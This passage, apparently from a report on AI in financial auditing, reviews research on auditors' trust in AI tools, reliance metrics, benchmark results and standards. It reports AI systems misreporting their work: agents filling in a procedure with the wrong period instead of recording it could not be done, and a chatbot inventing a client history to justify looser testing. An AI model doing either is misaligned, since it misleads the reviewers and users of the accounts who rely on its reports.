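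The result is less firm than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the case wrongly. With all 199 participants included, there was no longer reliable evidence that the effect of structure depended on the source. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so most were also reacting to something new. The working paper suggests that familiarity could make auditors more willing to rely on such systems. But it also cites earlier research in which people relied on an algorithm less readily once they had seen it make a mistake.

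The aversion seems to be worse when the AI's explanation is short. Commerford and Holman gave 98 audit managers a similar case, in which an insurer had set aside $560 million for claims and the audit firm's specialist thought it should be $588 million. The two figures differed because they used different forecasts of how much people would drive after the pandemic. When the report gave only a brief outline of the specialist's method, managers proposed an average adjustment of $12.8 million for an AI specialist and $19.2 million for a human one. When it also listed the factors behind the driving forecast, the averages were $16.7 million for the AI and $15.7 million for the human, so the preference for the human disappeared.

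This was partly because managers seemed to become more critical of the human. Neither change is statistically strong on its own, and the extra detail did not bring anyone close to $28 million. It may have made auditors judge the two sources more equally without making them much more willing to challenge the client.

### Auditors who feel that AI devalues their skills

One explanation for the aversion concerns auditors' confidence in their own skills more than the technology. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) argue that firms' enthusiasm for digital skills makes many experienced auditors feel inadequate, because these are the skills they are least sure of, and that these auditors protect themselves by discounting advice that relies on AI. *Contemporary Accounting Research* has since published the study, which consists of two experiments.

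Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, an article for practitioners. Highly experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills, and others about the importance of their weakest. In what they believed was a separate task, the auditors then assessed a discount rate that a client's management had used to value an asset.

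A valuation specialist advised the auditors that management's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, and only the extent to which the specialist had relied on AI to prepare the advice varied.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent and the advice was worse. This discounting disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skills.

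This comparison cannot show whether one exercise did harm or the other did good, so the second experiment added a group who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Moone (2026) reports in *Study*, an article from the researchers' university, that the participants came from major audit firms in the Netherlands and completed the task in person, with pen and paper. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave more weight to AI-reliant advice than those who had written about their commute. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, suggests that many auditors may feel inadequate even without prompting, because their work trains them to look for what is wrong.

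Both articles present the effects as clear but give no sizes, so a firm cannot use them to estimate how much it would gain from such an exercise. Because the advice was always good, the experiments also could not detect whether an auditor who feels more secure might accept bad AI-supported advice more readily.

### Why distrust of AI helped the client

A discount rate converts money expected in the future into a value today, and a lower rate gives a higher value. Suppose an asset will bring in $100 million in ten years' time. At 10% it is worth

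$100 million ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $38.6 million

today, while at 8% it is worth about $46.3 million. If the specialist supports 10% and management wants 8%, an auditor who dismisses the specialist's advice because it relied on AI is left with management's rate. She then accepts an asset value that is nearly $8 million too high. She may feel that she was being sceptical, but she directed her doubts at the evidence against the client and let the client's own estimate through.

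The same thing happened in *Man Versus Machine*, where every dollar that auditors subtracted from the AI's figure brought them closer to the bank's. When two pieces of evidence conflict, giving less weight to one usually means giving more to the other. So we can't infer much about an auditor's scepticism from her distrust of a tool unless we know what the tool reported. Nolder and Kadous's point about measurement applies here in reverse, because an auditor who rejects a correct warning does too little testing rather than too much.

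In a real audit, an auditor who doubts the AI's figure can also test it, consult a human specialist, or ask management to justify its choice of indices. The evidence standard requires a step of this kind when sources conflict. *Man Versus Machine* measured only the adjustment that auditors proposed, so a low adjustment could have come from an auditor who would have investigated further.

### When auditors over-rely and when they under-rely

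These results may be consistent with the evidence for automation bias. Any of several differences between the experiments might explain why auditors deferred to a tool in one and discounted it in another.

The weight auditors give AI output depends a good deal on whether it agrees with management. Koreff and Perreault's auditors gave too much weight to evidence from an impressive tool when it suited a partner who wanted less scepticism. Auditors gave too little weight to the Amadeus system, which contradicted management. Li and colleagues' seniors often failed to act on a correct warning when a colleague had made the charts. In each case auditors leaned towards the conclusion that would cause less trouble. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the human specialists contradicted management just as much as Amadeus did and auditors gave them more weight. Auditors did think AI evidence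 would be less likely to persuade management, but controlling for this belief did not remove the result. A better test would keep the source the same and vary only whether its evidence supported the client.

Whether the AI's output comes before or after another estimate may also matter. In the invented December sale, the auditor had no view of her own until the tool supplied one. In the bank case, management had already produced a figure and said that it preferred not to change it, so the AI's evidence had to displace an existing figure. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which people predicting students' performance preferred their own predictions to an algorithm's, even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate. This suggests that a machine has difficulty changing a view that someone has already formed. However, neither *Man Versus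 Machine* nor the self-affirmation experiments varied the order, so it remains a reasonable guess that order affects auditors.

Auditors at the same level can make either error. Peecher and colleagues' account best fits experienced auditors, who have invested more in traditional skills. But the seniors in *Man Versus Machine* had about four years' experience, much like those in Li and colleagues' experiment. Commerford and Holman's managers averaged nearly seven years, and their results did not depend on their experience.

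The type of task probably has some effect. Peters found too little scepticism towards automated tools on structured tasks, whereas the aversion appeared in complex estimates that have no single right answer. Auditors may think a machine is better suited to matching invoices than to valuing property. Another possible explanation is accountability, which Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. People who expect to answer for a decision, as in financial reporting, examine advice more critically, so a high but imperfect accuracy rate may draw their attention to an algorithm's flaws. The type of task still cannot explain why aversion in the bank case depended on how structured the client's process was, because the auditors' task was the same throughout.

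The form of the output deserves more attention. In the aversion experiments, the AI gave explicit advice, and its name or description prompted auditors to consider whether they trusted it. Much AI output in audits is instead a default that takes effect unless the auditor changes it, such as a risk rating already filled in or a sentence already in the workpaper.

In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) studied defaults without AI. They asked 111 junior auditors to rate 19 risk factors for a client, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some auditors used workpapers that already contained last year's ratings and evidence, while others started with blank workpapers and had last year's file for reference. Those with prefilled workpapers were worse at spotting the changed risks but better at leaving the unchanged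 ones alone, so the default's effect depended on whether last year's rating was still right.

Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why auditors stick with a default. Auditors who are unsure may take the default as a sign that the firm accepts that answer. They may also expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by keeping the default than by changing it, and keeping it takes less thought. The data gave some support to the first and third reasons. Answers to the questions about regret were not related to the results, possibly because the questions did not separate acting from failing to act.

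An AI-generated rating could have the same effect, and perhaps a stronger one, because it is presented as reflecting this year's facts. An auditor might then leave a tool's prefilled "low risk" rating unchanged and, on the same day, dispute its memo about an undervalued allowance. She could do both without changing her attitude to AI, because each spares her extra work or an argument with the client.

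Firms can also change how auditors respond to a system by how they describe it. Gies Business (2025), reporting on a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, notes that a firm's description of an AI's adaptability affects how much users trust and rely on it.

### What auditors say about AI

Surveys show that auditors use AI but are wary of it. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports a poll by Caseware, which sells audit software. Of the auditors polled, 66% were using AI in select functions and 53% said it could improve audit quality. Yet 88% agreed, at least to some degree, that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. While 48% said AI could erode public trust in the profession, 44% said it could not.

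Some 63% of respondents also found their tool neither comprehensive nor user-friendly, which is a sensible reason to rely on it less, not an aversion to algorithms. Caseware has a commercial interest in auditors' opinions of audit tools and in demand for better ones, so its figures are best read as a rough indication.

Public-sector auditors seem similar. In *From sceptics to enthusiasts*, Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues surveyed 557 external auditors from European national and regional audit institutions. The auditors saw strong benefits in automation, data analysis and text processing, but on average were only moderately willing to implement AI. They disagreed a good deal, and the researchers sorted them into sceptical, moderate and enthusiastic groups. The researchers link the moderate willingness to auditors' need to explain an output and trace it back to evidence, and to the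 support their organisations provide.

Such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In the Caseware poll, 64% said that professionals should always validate AI outputs that they rely on for a conclusion, but that doesn't show that they do so when a deadline is near. The experiments also found a gap between stated views and behaviour. The seniors in *Man Versus Machine* agreed about equally that their firm regarded its human specialists (5.9 out of 7) and its AI (5.6) as credible sources of evidence. Commerford and Holman's managers rated the AI slightly higher than the human specialists as an approved source. Both groups still gave the AI less weight than the specialists in at least one version of the case.

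### Measuring appropriate reliance

To judge whether auditors rely on a tool to the right extent, researchers have to observe how auditors use its answers. They usually record a person's own answer, show them the AI's, and then record their final answer. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

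For amounts, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an auditor first thinks an adjustment should be $10 million, sees the AI's figure of $28 million and settles on $19 million, her weight of advice is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's figure.

All three measures describe how much people rely on AI, but not whether they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance requires both using the AI's advice when it helps and disregarding it when it does not. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures these separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

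RAIR = switches to the right AI answer ÷ all cases where only the AI was right

RSR = right answers kept ÷ all cases where only the person was right

Suppose an auditor, Anna, works through test cases with known answers. In 40 of them, she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 30, so her RAIR is 75%. In another 20, she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 12, so her RSR is 60%. She therefore under-relies on the AI in ten cases (25% of 40) and over-relies on it in eight (40% of 20). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead reports the two error rates, as the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to and the share of right AI answers that they don't switch to.

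Anna switched in 38 of the 60 disagreements, or 63%. Two invented colleagues, Ben and Carla, could have the same switch fraction with very different results.

| Auditor | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong | Switch fraction | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 63% | 42 of 60 |
| Ben | 20 of 40 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 63% | 22 of 60 |
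| Carla | 38 of 40 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 63% | 58 of 60 |

Ben rejects half of the good answers and accepts nearly all of the bad ones. An overall acceptance rate hides this because his two kinds of error cancel out. It hides even more if it includes cases where the auditor and the AI agreed from the start. With 140 of those added, each of the three accepts the AI's answer in 178 of 200 cases, or 89%, so a firm that logs only acceptance rates could not tell Ben from Carla.

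The table also shows that Anna was right in 42 of the 60 cases, only two more than if she had always accepted the AI's answer.

Interpreting the experiments also requires both scores. *Man Versus Machine* and the self-affirmation study presented AI evidence that was meant to be sound, so they can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. An exercise that makes auditors accept more AI advice would raise RAIR but might also lower RSR. Researchers would have to test it with bad advice as well before calling it an improvement.

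These measures are hard to use in real audits. They require someone to know the right answer, and for many estimates nobody does. They also require the auditor to commit to an answer before she sees the output, a step the tool is usually meant to save her. Small samples also make the results imprecise. With only 20 cases, Anna's RSR of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 78%.

RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the auditor and the AI make the same mistake at the start, as often happens when neither notices that a document is missing. A firm would have to count these omission errors separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds that there is still little research on whether they are valid across fields.

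The scores also do not reflect how serious each error is. Accepting a wrong all-clear (over-reliance) and rejecting a correct warning (under-reliance) can both leave a misstatement in the accounts. Accepting a false alarm or rejecting a correct all-clear usually only wastes time. A firm that tests its staff would therefore learn more by reporting RAIR and RSR separately for warnings and for all-clears.

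## How an AI error becomes an unsupported audit finding

An AI tool can lead an auditor to an unsupported finding even when its output is correct. The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI distinguishes three risks to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient, or the auditor may misuse a sound output. The third risk is that the firm's methodology, its manual for carrying out audits, may permit an approach that falls short of auditing standards, even when the tool works well and staff follow the manual.

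### Deficient output

The FRC lists five deficiencies in language model output. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern an AI summary of one company's bank loan. The loan agreement requires the company's profit to be at least three times its interest bill at each year end.

| Deficiency | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model fabricates information | The summary cites a letter in which the bank waives this year's profit test. No such letter exists. |
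| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is missing | The summary leaves out the bank's right to demand immediate repayment if the company fails the test. |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | The agreement says the bank "may consider" an extension. The summary says the bank will extend the loan. |
| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The summary concludes that the company passed the December test because its June figures were good enough. |
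| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or an earlier output, without justification | The text gives a repayment date of 2027 and the table below it gives 2029. |

Several of these errors could lead the auditor to accept accounts that show the loan as due years from now when the bank could demand repayment immediately. Some are easier to catch than others. She can see the inconsistency on the page itself, and she will discover the hallucination if she asks for the letter. She can catch the distortion only by comparing the summary with the agreement's wording, and the omission only by reading parts of the agreement that the summary doesn't mention.

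An auditor's instructions and uploads can also cause deficient output. If she asks only for a summary of a complex document, the tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit. If she uploads last year's memo as background, outdated facts about the client may affect what the tool treats as important.

Errors can also build up in tools that work in several steps. The FRC warns that information can become distorted along the way even if each component performs as it should. Suppose each of four steps keeps 97% of the details that matter. If the losses are independent and no later step recovers them, the final output is missing about 11% of those details (1 − 0.97⁴). In an agentic system, the model that merges the results may also invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component.

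### Sound output that still misleads

In the FRC's example of misuse, an auditor uses a tool to check whether contracts contain leases and to summarise the relevant sections. She mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contracts, so she does no other work to identify obligations that may require provisions (liabilities whose timing or amount is uncertain). If one contract obliges the client to clean up a polluted site, the summary will not mention it because the tool was set up to find leases, and the accounts may then omit a liability. Testing the tool beforehand would not reveal the problem, because the tool worked as intended.

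An audit team has even less chance of noticing a fault in the methodology, because the team is following instructions. The FRC observes that AI procedures may produce results for every item in a population instead of a sample, but that the results may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing. A firm can easily overstate the value of such results. For example, its manual might let auditors accept sales as genuine if a tool matches every sales entry to an invoice. The tool might correctly match all 50,000 entries, but if the client produced both the entries and the invoices, the matches do not show that the customers exist or received anything. An auditor who traced 60 of the sales to signed delivery notes and bank receipts would have better evidence, though about fewer sales. The faulty rule would also affect every audit that used it.

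### From the output to the signed report

The invented December sale shows how an omission in one AI output can affect the audit opinion. The tool's report cited the delivery note but left out the email about returns. Suppose the sale was worth $4 million and the audit team treats misstatements above $3 million as material.

The auditor writes in her workpaper that the client delivered the goods on 28 December and recorded the revenue in the right year. Her manager opens the delivery note, finds the date and agrees. The workpaper lists only the document she relied on, not those she didn't open, so nothing in it leads him to the email. In his summary for the engagement partner, he writes that the team tested year-end sales and found no exceptions. The partner expected this result and signs.

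The claim broadens at each stage, but the evidence stays the same. The tool established one delivery date. The workpaper used that date to support a conclusion about the accounting for a sale, and the manager's summary made that conclusion part of a broader one about year-end sales. Three people seem to have agreed, but the delivery note is the only document any of them examined. If the client should have expected the customer to return everything, the accounts overstate revenue by $4 million and the opinion is wrong.

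A junior auditor who overlooked the email could have started the same sequence without any AI. But one AI tool may process every sales folder on the audit, and if it ignores emails in one folder, it probably ignores them in the others too. Four sales of $1 million with the same problem would together be material, although none is on its own.

The software at fault may also belong to the client, like the costing system in the IAASB's timber example. The auditor wanted to know how much the timber's actual cost differed from its standard cost, the planned figure that many manufacturers use to value stock during the year. The IAASB gives no amounts, so suppose the company holds 10,000 cubic metres at a standard cost of $300 per cubic metre. The system shows an actual cost of $360, but the true cost is $270. The auditor would calculate that the stock cost $600,000 more than planned, when it cost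 $300,000 less. Her work would support a value of $3.6 million for timber that cost $2.7 million. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will find no mistake in it, because the error is in the cost figure the auditor took from the system.

The system might equally have been right, if the company had fixed its prices a year earlier, before the market fell. The auditor's conclusion would then be true but still unsupported, because she left the conflict unresolved. Checking a few purchase invoices might have resolved it.

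An auditor can reach a true conclusion through a worthless procedure. Suppose 95 of a client's 100 contracts contain no penalty clause. A broken tool that reports "no penalty clause" every time will be right about those 95 and miss the clause in the other five. If the auditor accepts its answer for any one contract, her conclusion will probably be true, but the answer gives her no evidence because it would have been the same whatever the contract contained. People who use the accounts cannot repeat the audit, so they depend on the auditor to use procedures that would reveal a problem if there were one.

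### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

Omissions in an AI summary are harder for a reviewer to catch than invented facts because they leave no specific claim to check. Every sentence in the summary may be true, and every citation may lead to a real page, even when something important is missing. The reviewer can find the gap only by reading the source or by knowing the subject well enough to expect what was left out. Looking up one citation may take a minute, but checking for omissions can take as long as the work the tool was supposed to save.

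According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), it is surprisingly hard to notice that important information is missing. Psychologists call this general difficulty omission neglect. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) connects it to the feature-positive effect, people's tendency to detect what is present more readily than what is absent. The paper argues that people can recognise an absence if something prompts them to form an expectation first. The auditor in the IAASB's garden centre example caught the gap in her tool's patterns this way, because she expected no revenue while the centre was closed.

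The evidence on professionals who review AI drafts is less clear, and it comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each, so people may miss most errors of both kinds.

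*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI drafts. The invention was a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions were harder to judge. When the physicians wrote their own notes on the same cases, they left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that some of the "omissions" were details a competent person might reasonably skip. Auditors would face a similar difficulty, because every summary leaves something out and only someone who understands the audit's risks can judge whether it left out too much.

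The difference is much clearer when the reviewer is another AI system. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one version that contained a single known error. They asked language models to check the notes against a transcript of the consultation, and measured how often the models scored the flawed version below the sound one. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight task setups, the rate was 79–94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Most of these tests did not allow extended reasoning, so they may understate what a slower and more expensive review could do.

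*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap with lists of acceptable answers. Models reviewing a list caught 71–86% of the wrong entries researchers had added, but only 10–15% of the right entries researchers had removed. A model can judge the entries it is given, but it must generate a missing entry before it can restore it. These figures come from a fairly weak form of review, with one model and no extra information.

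Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But their best single-prompt version flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes. None of this research used audit documents, but it gives good reason to doubt that a second AI system will find what the first one left out.

Omissions matter more in auditing than in many other fields because management may prefer them too. *Error or Fraud?* (2020) reports experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. Managers who misstated the accounts chose to omit a transaction rather than record it wrongly, and to omit critical information from supporting documents. Even a complete and accurate AI summary of those documents would not reveal what management had withheld.

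### When two checks are not independent

Human review is the usual protection against AI errors, but how much it adds depends on whether the reviewer misses the same problems as the tool. Suppose 40 of a client's contracts contain a problem. A tool misses 10% of them, and a reviewer who works alone misses 30%. If the two checks are independent, the reviewer will miss 30% of the four contracts that got past the tool, so the share that both miss is

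0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

or about one contract in 40. But the reviewer sees the tool's report before she looks at the contracts. If a clean report makes her less careful, she may miss 80% of the problems that the tool missed.

| Situation | Missed by the tool | Share of those that the reviewer also misses | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | no tool | not applicable | 12 of 40 (30%) |
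| Good tool, independent reviewer | 4 | 30% | 1.2 of 40 (3%) |
| Good tool, reviewer trusts a clean report | 4 | 80% | 3.2 of 40 (8%) |
| Poor tool, reviewer trusts a clean report | 20 | 80% | 16 of 40 (40%) |

With the good tool, automation bias more than doubles the share of problems missed, from 3% to 8%, but this is still far below the 30% that the reviewer misses on her own. With a tool that misses half of the problems, the same bias makes the audit worse than it would be without the tool. The tool stops helping when it misses more than 37.5% of the problems, because 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30.

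These figures are based on the assumptions that the reviewer looks at every contract, reacts to a clean report the same way whichever tool she uses, and follows up every problem the tool finds. They also depend on all problems being equally serious and on false alarms doing no harm. In practice she would probably trust a good tool more than a poor one. But even if she caught none of the problems the good tool missed, she would miss only 10% of all the problems.

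The assumption about follow-up is the most doubtful, because many of the audit seniors in Li and colleagues' study did not act on a correct warning. The good tool finds 36 of the 40 problems. If the reviewer dismisses a quarter of those warnings, she misses nine problems. Adding the 3.2 that both checks miss brings the total to 12.2, slightly more than she would have missed working alone.

The tool and the reviewer can also miss the same problems without any bias, because some contracts are hard for both to read. The reviewer would have missed those problems anyway, so the tool has done no harm. Shared difficulty could explain the 8% in the table but not the 40%, because a reviewer who works as carefully as before cannot miss more than the 30% she misses alone. If a firm found that its staff missed more problems with a tool than without it, that would be good evidence that the tool had changed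 how they worked.

### How well models perform audit tasks

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The study created six synthetic audits, averaging 179 files each, and gave 11 leading models 45 workpapers to complete. Each model attempted each workpaper eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable check in a marking scheme of about ten, which covered selected amounts, calculations and conclusions.

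Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best at the settings used in the main comparison. It met 96% of the individual checks, but only 69% of its workpapers passed. These figures are consistent because a workpaper with ten items, each with a 96% chance of being right, would have all ten right about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 44% of workpapers at medium effort and 71% at its maximum setting, which took three times as long and cost nearly three times as much.

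The average pass rate across all 11 models varied enormously with the type of work.

| Workpaper | Average pass rate | Estimated time for a human auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 95% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52% | 3–5 hours |
| Risk testing of journal entries | 17% | 6–10 hours |
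| Revenue | 8% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4% | 6–10 hours |

An auditor who gets used to a tool on journal-entry completeness would badly misjudge its performance on revenue. The median model run took between 7 and 12 minutes on every type of workpaper, so she could not tell from the run time that performance differed.

Over repeated attempts, Claude Opus 5.5's failures recurred on particular workpapers. It passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44%), passed none on about six, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same 69% chance of passing on every attempt, it would pass all eight on only about 5% of the workpapers (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). An auditor who runs the same model twice and gets the same answer therefore has weaker evidence that the answer is right than if two colleagues had agreed on it.

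Auditors who examined the failures found four common types, some of which directly produce unsupported findings. Some agents checked receivables against a client-prepared report of cash receipts, although the bank statement was available. The amounts might well agree, but the evidence would be weaker than the auditor needed. Others looked in the most obvious document, such as a shipping schedule, and concluded that the information did not exist when the full shipping log contained it. Agents also added figures to a table without considering how they would affect the totals.

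The remaining type of error was completing items that should have been left open. One procedure required examining transactions from after the year end, but the files contained none. An agent documented work on transactions from the year under audit instead of recording that it could not perform the procedure. A reviewer who sees a completed section may not notice that it covers the wrong period. An empty section would have been much safer, because it would have prompted the reviewer to ask the client for the records.

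Huang and colleagues also tested AI systems as reviewers, using a different set of 45 tasks that began from workpapers other models had completed. Only 13 of these workpapers initially met the standard. That rose to 28 after Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed and corrected them, and to 15 after GPT-6 Astra did the same at medium effort. Every model improved the average, but some workpapers got worse. The agents' writing also made human review harder. It explained at length how the agent had worked, often in sentence fragments, and made it less clear what the evidence showed, which can hide errors just as smooth prose can.

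These results have limits. Modus Audit, which employs several of the researchers, supported the study. The synthetic files are tidier than most clients' records, and the agents could not ask the client for anything. A pass covers only the items on the marking scheme. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for human auditors, so the results do not show that models perform worse than the junior staff who usually do this work.

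Tasks that require connecting several documents seem especially risky. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions whose answers depended on a chain of facts in different files. For example, to decide whether an investment fund may buy more of a holding, an analyst has to find the rules in force on the date of the meeting, the clause that limits concentration and the fund's latest value. When the chain was five steps long, the agents were right between 38% and 71% of the time, and they expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. An auditor who traces a sale from order to payment follows a similar chain, although the questions tested were not audit tasks.

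Fraud may be even harder for models. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company filings and enforcement records, and finds that models struggle to combine the figures, management's account of them and how the fraud worked. It mainly tested smaller open models, with a few from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the strongest current systems may do better.

Earlier results are useful mainly for showing which errors lead to less audit work. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date, could tell that accounts did not match the underlying transactions but were poor at identifying the type of error and correcting it. Pierpoint's *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), an informal test for the accountancy body ICAEW, tried three chatbots on an invented luxury retailer. One did not identify revenue recognition as a risk,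 although auditing standards presume that it carries a risk of fraud.

Another chatbot set performance materiality, the lower threshold that auditors use to plan their testing, at 75% of overall materiality. It justified this high figure partly by claiming that the client had no significant history of misstatements, but Pierpoint notes that the chatbots had no information about earlier misstatements. Firms usually reserve 75% for low-risk clients and use 50% for high-risk ones. If overall materiality were £1 million, the invented history would help raise the threshold from £500,000 to £750,000 for a high-risk client. The team would then do less testing across the whole audit, and no single workpaper would contain a visible mistake.

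### Errors that got past firms and clients

Large accounting firms have published reports containing AI errors, though these reports were not financial statement audits. Ghani, an accounting manager, describes several cases in the magazine of the professional body ACCA. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department after submitting a report with fabricated citations. A similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada a month later. Deloitte acknowledged the errors in both cases and submitted corrected reports.

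In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report. According to one investigation that Ghani cites, up to 60% of its references were hallucinations. The report's figures were also inconsistent. In its summary, the world market for loyalty points was worth more than $200 billion, with 30–50% of that unused, but on later pages the unused points alone were worth more than $200 billion. In June 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, identified hallucinations in a KPMG International report about agentic AI, including inaccurate case studies.

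Ghani blames reviewers for trusting the output too readily, and thinks the firms almost certainly did some review before publishing. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence of who reviewed these reports or how. Automation bias is one explanation, but a rushed review or no review would have had the same result.

The cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders could check, such as a reference that did not exist or two figures in the same document that did not match. Outsiders had no comparable way to discover what the reports had left out. Audit workpapers are confidential, so outsiders cannot perform even these simple checks on them, and the lack of similar public cases in financial statement audits is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

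The client's own managers might notice a mistake, since they know the business and have reason to challenge an auditor who wants to change their figures. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) summarises a relevant experiment by Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie. The 115 participants were financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Each considered the value of an invented company's patent and received an estimate from the company's auditor. The researchers varied whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI system, and whether the company used human specialists or AI for its financial reporting.

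When the company used AI itself, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if AI rather than a person had produced it, a difference of about $1.05 million in the patent's value. When the company relied on human specialists, executives rated the AI's estimate about as reasonable as the human one and showed none of the aversion to AI that made auditors in *Man Versus Machine* give up their own firm's AI evidence.

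The experiment is only weak evidence that clients would miss an AI error. The summary mentions no planted error, so the experiment measured how far executives accepted an estimate, not whether they could recognise a bad one. If the auditor's figure was sound, accepting it was the right decision. The experiment also concerned an adjustment the auditor had proposed. When a tool misses a problem, the auditor proposes no adjustment, so management has nothing to examine or dispute.

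## What auditing standards require, and what inspections have found

Current auditing standards allow an auditor to rely on AI output, but she remains responsible for the evidence behind her opinion even if the tool is wrong. Most of the duties that apply are general. Standard-setters have addressed automation bias almost entirely in explanation and guidance, not in binding rules.

### What binds an auditor today

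An International Standard on Auditing (ISA) contains requirements, which bind the auditor, and application material, which explains how to meet them but adds no duties. The IAASB also publishes non-authoritative material, such as the document with the timber and garden centre cases. An auditor can ignore that document without breaching a standard.

The requirement that matters most for AI is in ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, which says an auditor must consider whether the information she uses as evidence is relevant and reliable. If the client produced the information, she must also evaluate its accuracy and completeness as far as necessary. In the hypothetical example of the December sale, the auditor did not meet the standard because the delivery note was relevant to only part of her conclusion.

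ISA 220 (Revised), which deals with quality on a single audit, requires the engagement partner to determine that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources, including technology, and to take responsibility for how the team uses them. The standard mentions automation bias only in its application material, as one of several unconscious biases that can weaken scepticism. No rule prohibits automation bias itself, but if the bias leaves the partner's opinion without enough evidence, she breaches the rules on evidence.

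The firm's own duties come from ISQM 1, the international standard on quality management. As the FRC explains, the UK version requires a system that gives reasonable assurance that staff carry out audits in line with professional standards. Many firms certify their tools to meet this duty, and decide for themselves how widely to define each use and how much testing it needs.

The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), a list of technology problems the board might address, shows where these duties are hard to apply. Some AI tools are "black boxes" whose reasoning is difficult to understand. Engagement teams can now obtain or build tools that their firm has never approved. Suppliers often withhold technical details to protect their intellectual property, so a firm that buys a tool may struggle to establish that it works as intended. The board heard that this makes leaders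 of smaller firms reluctant to buy tools, because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Those firms may therefore forgo a useful tool regardless of their auditors' attitude to algorithms.

More than 240 people took part in roundtables on these problems in 2025. According to the IAASB, they broadly agreed that the quality management standards were a strong foundation but wanted more practical guidance. The board responded by approving work on non-authoritative material, which will not create new duties.

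### The revised fraud standard

ISA 240 (Revised), the standard on fraud, applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies with a calendar financial year, it first applies to the 2027 accounts, which most auditors will sign off in 2028.

The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) describes two deletions from the earlier text. That text told auditors to stay sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty. The board removed the reference to past experience because it might encourage auditors to rely on it. The board also removed a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Auditors must still investigate doubtful documents.

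The revised standard also requires auditors to design their fraud procedures without favouring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that may contradict it. Before the audit ends, they must evaluate whether their fraud risk assessments are still appropriate. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) calls this a "stand-back" requirement.

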